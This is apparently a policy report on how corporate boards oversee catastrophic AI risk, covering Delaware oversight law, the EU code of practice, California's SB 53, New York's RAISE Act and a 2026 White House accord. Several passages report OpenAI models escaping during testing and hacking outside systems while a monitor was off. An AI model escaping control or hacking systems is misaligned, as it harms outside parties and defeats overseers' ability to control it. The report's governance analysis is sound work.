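Anthropic staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Such a model might never come up for a release decision, but it could still escape during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July, or help build a more capable successor that nobody has approved. To cover these risks, a board would have to require its own approval earlier, such as before the company gives a new model access to its internal systems.

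The report also raises the question of whether each board's directors heard these doubts from managers or read about them in the news. Either board could answer this within a week. A short anonymous survey of technical staff, with results sent directly to the safety committee, would show directors how many people share these doubts.

### The boards against the four conditions

| Board | Precise limit | Measurement | Reports to directors | Enforcement |
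|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Defines severe harm but not how likely it may be | Many tests, but a key monitor was off before the Hugging Face incident | Strong rights to information; unknown whether warnings arrived before July 2026 | Written power to halt releases; two formal delays |
| Anthropic | No published probability of catastrophe that it would refuse to accept | Regular risk reports, with some outside review | A safety committee and a trust, with no public record of what they hear | Managers decide most releases; no known refusal by directors |
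| Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX | Limits on abilities, or scores not tied to harm | Mostly the companies' own tests | Little is public | Founders can choose the directors |

No board in the table meets all four conditions, and all of them fail the first, which would be the easiest to fix. OpenAI does best on enforcement because its committee has an explicit power and some record of using it. Its reporting is the most doubtful part, but we know that only because an incident exposed it. Anthropic's directors look more independent than OpenAI's, though nobody outside the company has seen them use that independence. Less has been written about Anthropic's reporting, but that is not a reason to rank it above OpenAI's.

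Most of what outsiders know comes from disclosures that others forced the companies to make. Kolter spoke about the delays because Musk had sued. The committee's powers are public because two attorneys general wrote them down, Anthropic's voting rules are public because securities law requires it, and the July incident came out because Hugging Face reported it. Like the inquiries into banks and disasters, these sources mostly record conflict and failure, so they wouldn't show a committee that had quietly persuaded managers to drop a dangerous project. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure.

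OpenAI and Anthropic could change this without revealing anything useful to a rival. Each could publish, with a six-month lag, a list of the times its directors delayed a model or asked for more evidence, and OpenAI already has two to include. Each entry would give the type of danger, the length of any delay and what the company changed as a result.

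## Laws, court rulings and pledges that act on boards from outside

Directors who set no limit on catastrophic AI risk, or who ignore one they have set, will seldom be held liable in court. US corporate law mainly punishes directors who act in bad faith, and no US or EU law defines how much catastrophic risk from AI is too much. Newer rules in the European Union, California and New York require frontier developers to write down their own limits. In September 2026, six technology companies also promised to have a board committee oversee their safety controls. These measures do more to inform directors than to make them choose a limit.

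### How the duty of oversight developed

Many large US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business, are incorporated in Delaware. Its courts hold directors to a duty of care, which means making decisions diligently, and a duty of loyalty, which includes acting in good faith. A shareholder who thinks directors have failed in these duties can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The courts developed the duty of oversight through three such suits.

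Caremark, a health care company, paid about $250 million in the 1990s after the authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have known. When Delaware's Court of Chancery approved a settlement in 1996, it said that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings such problems to their attention. It also called the shareholders' claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

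*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned a bank that paid $50 million after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the Caremark test and made it part of the duty of loyalty. Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* explains that this matters because most company charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but no charter can protect them if they act in bad faith. The bank's directors won because they had approved a compliance programme and received regular reports on it.

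In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the court allowed a lawsuit against Blue Bell's directors to proceed after three people died from listeria in the company's ice cream. According to the complaint, which the court had to read in the plaintiff's favour at that stage, managers received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings don't mention listeria. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule about what managers had to report. Blue Bell's lawyers pointed to its sanitation manuals, outside audits and government inspections. The court answered that these showed what managers did, but the directors' duty requires a system that reports to the board.

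These cases leave directors with two ways to breach the duty:

1. They completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
2. They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring warnings that they know about.

### Why bad faith is hard to prove

Both kinds of breach require bad faith, so a court asks whether directors tried to oversee the company and largely ignores how well they did. Strine notes that shareholders usually lose because they have to admit that the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors. In 2015, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of General Motors, although the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths. The company had a system for reporting risk to the board, and the shareholders argued only that it should have been better.

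Directors normally decide whether their company sues anyone, so a shareholder must also give the court reason to doubt that a majority of them could decide impartially. At Blue Bell, this depended on one director, a retired executive whom the chief executive's family had promoted throughout his career. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him.

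The hospital group's directors would easily meet this standard. Patient safety matters as much to a hospital as food safety does to an ice cream maker, so the directors might be liable if they had never asked for any report on their AI scan readers. But a one-page quarterly report would probably satisfy the court, even if the departments were undercounting missed cases. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board safety committees, so a shareholder would find it hard to claim that either has no system at all.

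Oxford Law Blogs reports that a ruling about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to officers below the board, for their own areas, though lawyers still debate the extension. If it holds, a head of safety who withheld the result of a failed test might be liable even if the directors knew nothing about it.

### Breaking the law and taking a lawful risk

Delaware's courts treat illegal conduct differently from risky conduct. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored signs of danger. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2009. Investing in mortgages is legal, and it is the directors' job to decide how much of that risk to take. If judges could punish directors for every risk that turned out badly, directors would avoid good risks as well as bad ones. But directors may not choose to break the law because it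 is profitable. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the legal scholar Robert Rhee classifies a knowing violation of law as a form of bad faith in its own right.

Delaware's courts leave directors to decide how much risk a company takes, and setting a risk appetite is such a decision. Suppose a frontier developer's board receives one report that staff trained a model on pirated books, and another estimating that the model has a one in 200 chance each year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. Directors would be in more legal danger if they ignored the first report, because copying the books may be illegal, while no statute forbids a risk of one in 200.

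That deference makes sense when shareholders bear the losses, since they chose to invest and can spread their money among many companies, but it makes much less sense when most of the victims would be people outside the company. Courts have not created an exception for such cases, though, and a derivative suit is a poor place to create one because any damages go to the company rather than the victims.

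Shareholders may have some room to bring claims over risks that no statute covers. After hackers used the software company SolarWinds to reach thousands of its customers, shareholders sued its directors for neglecting cybersecurity. Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* cites the case to support the idea that directors' duty of oversight can cover a risk that no binding law addresses. For the duty to apply, the company must depend heavily on the part of its business at risk, and non-binding industry standards must point to a duty to act. Frontier AI fits both conditions quite well. But the case is weak support for a claim about AI, because the SolarWinds shareholders lost in 2022 and their complaint had not shown that the company broke any law.

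Setting a precise risk appetite can either hurt or help directors legally. If a board sets a risk limit of one in 10,000, receives an estimate of one in 1,000 and does nothing, its own minutes will show that it knew the limit had been exceeded. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against writing down a number. But a written limit, with regular reports on whether the company is meeting it, is also strong evidence that the directors were trying to oversee the risk. Boeing's directors won their case in 2026 largely because the records showed that they had often discussed safety.

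### The first AI suits

The lawyers Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis reported in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (May 2026) that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* said much the same.

Shareholders have since sued elsewhere. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a case against Apple's directors and executives in a California federal court. On November 11, 2026, an Alphabet shareholder, Phil Rosen, sued 13 of the company's leaders, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, in the same state. According to *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026), the complaint alleges that they let Google train its AI on pirated books, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors the work was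 responsible. It also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it bought back $169.6 billion of its own shares, because investors didn't know about the legal risk. Rosen wants damages, the return of executives' pay and changes to how the board oversees compliance. No court has tested these allegations.

Both suits concern copying, which a statute covers, and not dangerous abilities or loss of control. If they succeed, directors will have good reason to ask where the training data came from, but no new reason to ask how likely a model is to kill people.

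In March 2025 Delaware also narrowed the records that shareholders can demand before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and papers given to directors. Those records would have been enough for the Blue Bell case, which rested on what the minutes left out. They would be less useful for finding a warning that staff exchanged by email and never sent to the board. The advice to keep testing at OpenAI in June 2026 would be an example, if nobody passed it on to the board.

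Oversight claims still sometimes survive a motion to dismiss, but very few get much further. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss one involving the drug maker Teligent, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog describes the Meta privacy case of July 2025 as perhaps the first such claim against a public company's director to reach trial, 29 years after Caremark.

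### What the European Union asks of a board

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can do so. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

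The safety chapter comes closer than any US law to requiring a risk appetite. For each systemic risk, including help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, a company must write down in advance how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers based at least on the model's capabilities. One tier must be one the model hasn't yet reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not go ahead with development or release until it has reduced the risk.

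But the company still chooses the level, so it can comply by defining a tier such as "automates attacks on well-defended systems" without saying what chance of disaster it will tolerate. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote partly for the EU, does roughly this. The Commission can challenge a company's reasons, but it has no number of its own to judge them against.

The code is more specific about who does what. A company is presumed to meet its requirement on responsibilities if it does the following:

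- It gives oversight of systemic risk to a committee of directors or another suitable independent body.
- It makes senior executives responsible for managing the risks that their own parts of the business create.
- It has an executive who does not run research or products monitor those risks and support the people who manage them.
- It has someone such as a head of internal audit check the system and report to the directors who supervise management.

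This is close to the arrangement banks use. Following it would fill some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in frontier developers' frameworks, such as the lack of internal audit.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $67 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission must investigate and hear a company before fining it, so the first four months are weak evidence of how strict it will be.

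### California, New York and the price of a broken promise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic abilities, applies safeguards, manages the risks of models it uses internally and ensures that staff follow these processes. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require directors to approve them. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

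The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Anthropic earns $16.8 billion a quarter, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

A less noticed part of SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risk report serious dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This way, warnings reach directors without passing through any level of management. A quarter is a long time at a company that may train and release a model within one, but no other law, ruling or pledge discussed here sets as firm a deadline for informing directors.

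New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended law requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The deleted ban was vague, but it was the only rule in either state that would have made it illegal to release a model because of its risk.

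#### Do these penalties reward vague promises?

If a state fines companies for breaking their promises, a company can protect itself by promising less. For example, a developer that promises to stop at least 90% of test attacks might have a 20% chance of breaking that promise. If it promises only to maintain "appropriate safeguards", it might be impossible to prove that it broke its promise.

The fine itself can't explain much of this temptation, because a 20% chance of a $1 million fine costs $200,000 on average, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Bad publicity and lawsuits from customers or investors would cost far more, and a company that broke a precise promise would face some of that even without SB 53.

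Events since the law took effect give the objection some support. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous, and the ambiguity helped it argue that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. In May it published a separate governance framework for California and the EU, which omits the older document's promise to halt development. But the law is at most part of the explanation for weaker commitments. Stelling and colleagues had found companies weakening theirs before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

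A law can avoid the problem by specifying what a promise must contain. The EU code partly does this by requiring measurable tiers, while California's SB 53 accepts almost any threshold a company describes. The objection is therefore fairly strong against SB 53 and much weaker against the code. A company with a vague framework still faces some legal risk in California, because SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

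### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a short document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises its terms. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

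1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
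4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this work. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The arrangement is good for reporting. Directors would hear from the people who run the controls and from two groups who check them, so a chief executive could not easily keep a serious failure from the board. The need for this was plain on the day of the signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

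But the accord sets no risk tolerance, technical standard or penalty. Its auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its monitor to catch 60% of attacks and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor is operating as intended. Nobody in the four layers has to ask whether 60% is enough. The board committee could ask, but the accord gives it no express power to halt a model and sets no deadline for telling it about an incident.

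#### Defenders and critics

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reports, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg also described it as a start, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, considers the accord in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

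Critics object mostly to the lack of enforcement. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, points out that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary promises need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions.

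The defenders' best argument is speed, since Congress was deadlocked on AI and a company can set up a committee in weeks. The promise may also carry more legal weight than "morally binding" suggests, though it falls far short of a penalty. If courts ever accept that non-binding industry standards can create a duty to act, a shareholder could cite the accord against directors who promised a committee and never formed one.

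#### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord requires an independent assessor but doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could still keep its promise if it hired the firm that helped design its controls, or asked for a study so narrow that it left out the main danger. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside review of the assessors' own work.

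Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so such rules would probably bring it business. The rules could also exclude unaccredited research groups that know how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and professional auditors each have skills the other lacks. A committee could hire one of each.

Who chooses and pays the assessor matters at least as much as the assessor's qualifications. At US listed companies, the audit committee must hire the financial auditor, so managers can't dismiss one who finds a problem. The accord has no equivalent rule for AI, though any board could quickly adopt one. The accord uses the word "independent" just as loosely for the board committee. At companies where a founder chooses the directors, committee members can have no business ties to the company and still depend on the founder for their seats.

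Some signatories now have parts of this arrangement. In November, OpenAI, which already had its Safety and Security Committee, announced its pilot with four outside assessors. Anthropic's October share filing describes a safety and risk committee. Neither company has shown that it acted because of the accord, and little is public about what the other four have done.

### A proposal to make some of it law

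In November 2026 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that outlines legislation for frontier developers. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

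The wait would address a danger that powers over releases do not, since a company can use a model to build its successor without selling it. The wait would also make caution easier for directors. A board that delays alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, but it gives up much less if the law delays every company in the same position.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to serve their own interests. The worry is reasonable, because if assessments cost $20 million per model (an invented figure), that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's yearly revenue but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. But a revenue threshold like California's would exempt the start-up, and the waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including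 Amodei's own. An official who can block training could also use that power against a company for political reasons, so the law would need clear grounds for a block and a quick appeal to a court.

### Which conditions each instrument supplies

| Instrument | Precise limit | Measurement | Reports to directors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's duty of oversight | None | None | Directors must try to set up a system | Damages after the harm, only for bad faith |
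| EU code | Measurable tiers, at a level the company chooses | Required tests, with reports to the regulator | A suitable oversight body and independent checks | Fines up to 3% of turnover, and withdrawal of models, under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | The company's own thresholds | The company's own methods | Anonymous staff warnings every quarter | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The company's own thresholds | The company's own methods | No comparable channel | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
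| White House accord | None | Outside assessors, with no common standard | A committee that hears from control teams and auditors | None |
| Amodei's proposal | A waiting period, but no stated level of acceptable risk | Mandatory assessments and outside tests | Embedded evaluators could report to directors | Government power to block training |

The EU code gives boards the most guidance on risk appetite, but no law, court ruling or pledge states an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set one, but regulators have so far left this decision to the companies.

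A board that wanted to bind itself could combine these rules by putting a precise limit in the framework that California requires, such as the share of attacks that safeguards must stop before a model is released. Breaking that limit would violate a statute, even though the board chose the number. Directors who knew of repeated breaches and did nothing would no longer be taking a lawful business risk, so the duty of oversight would probably apply to them. Their successors could still loosen the limit, but they would have to publish and explain the change.
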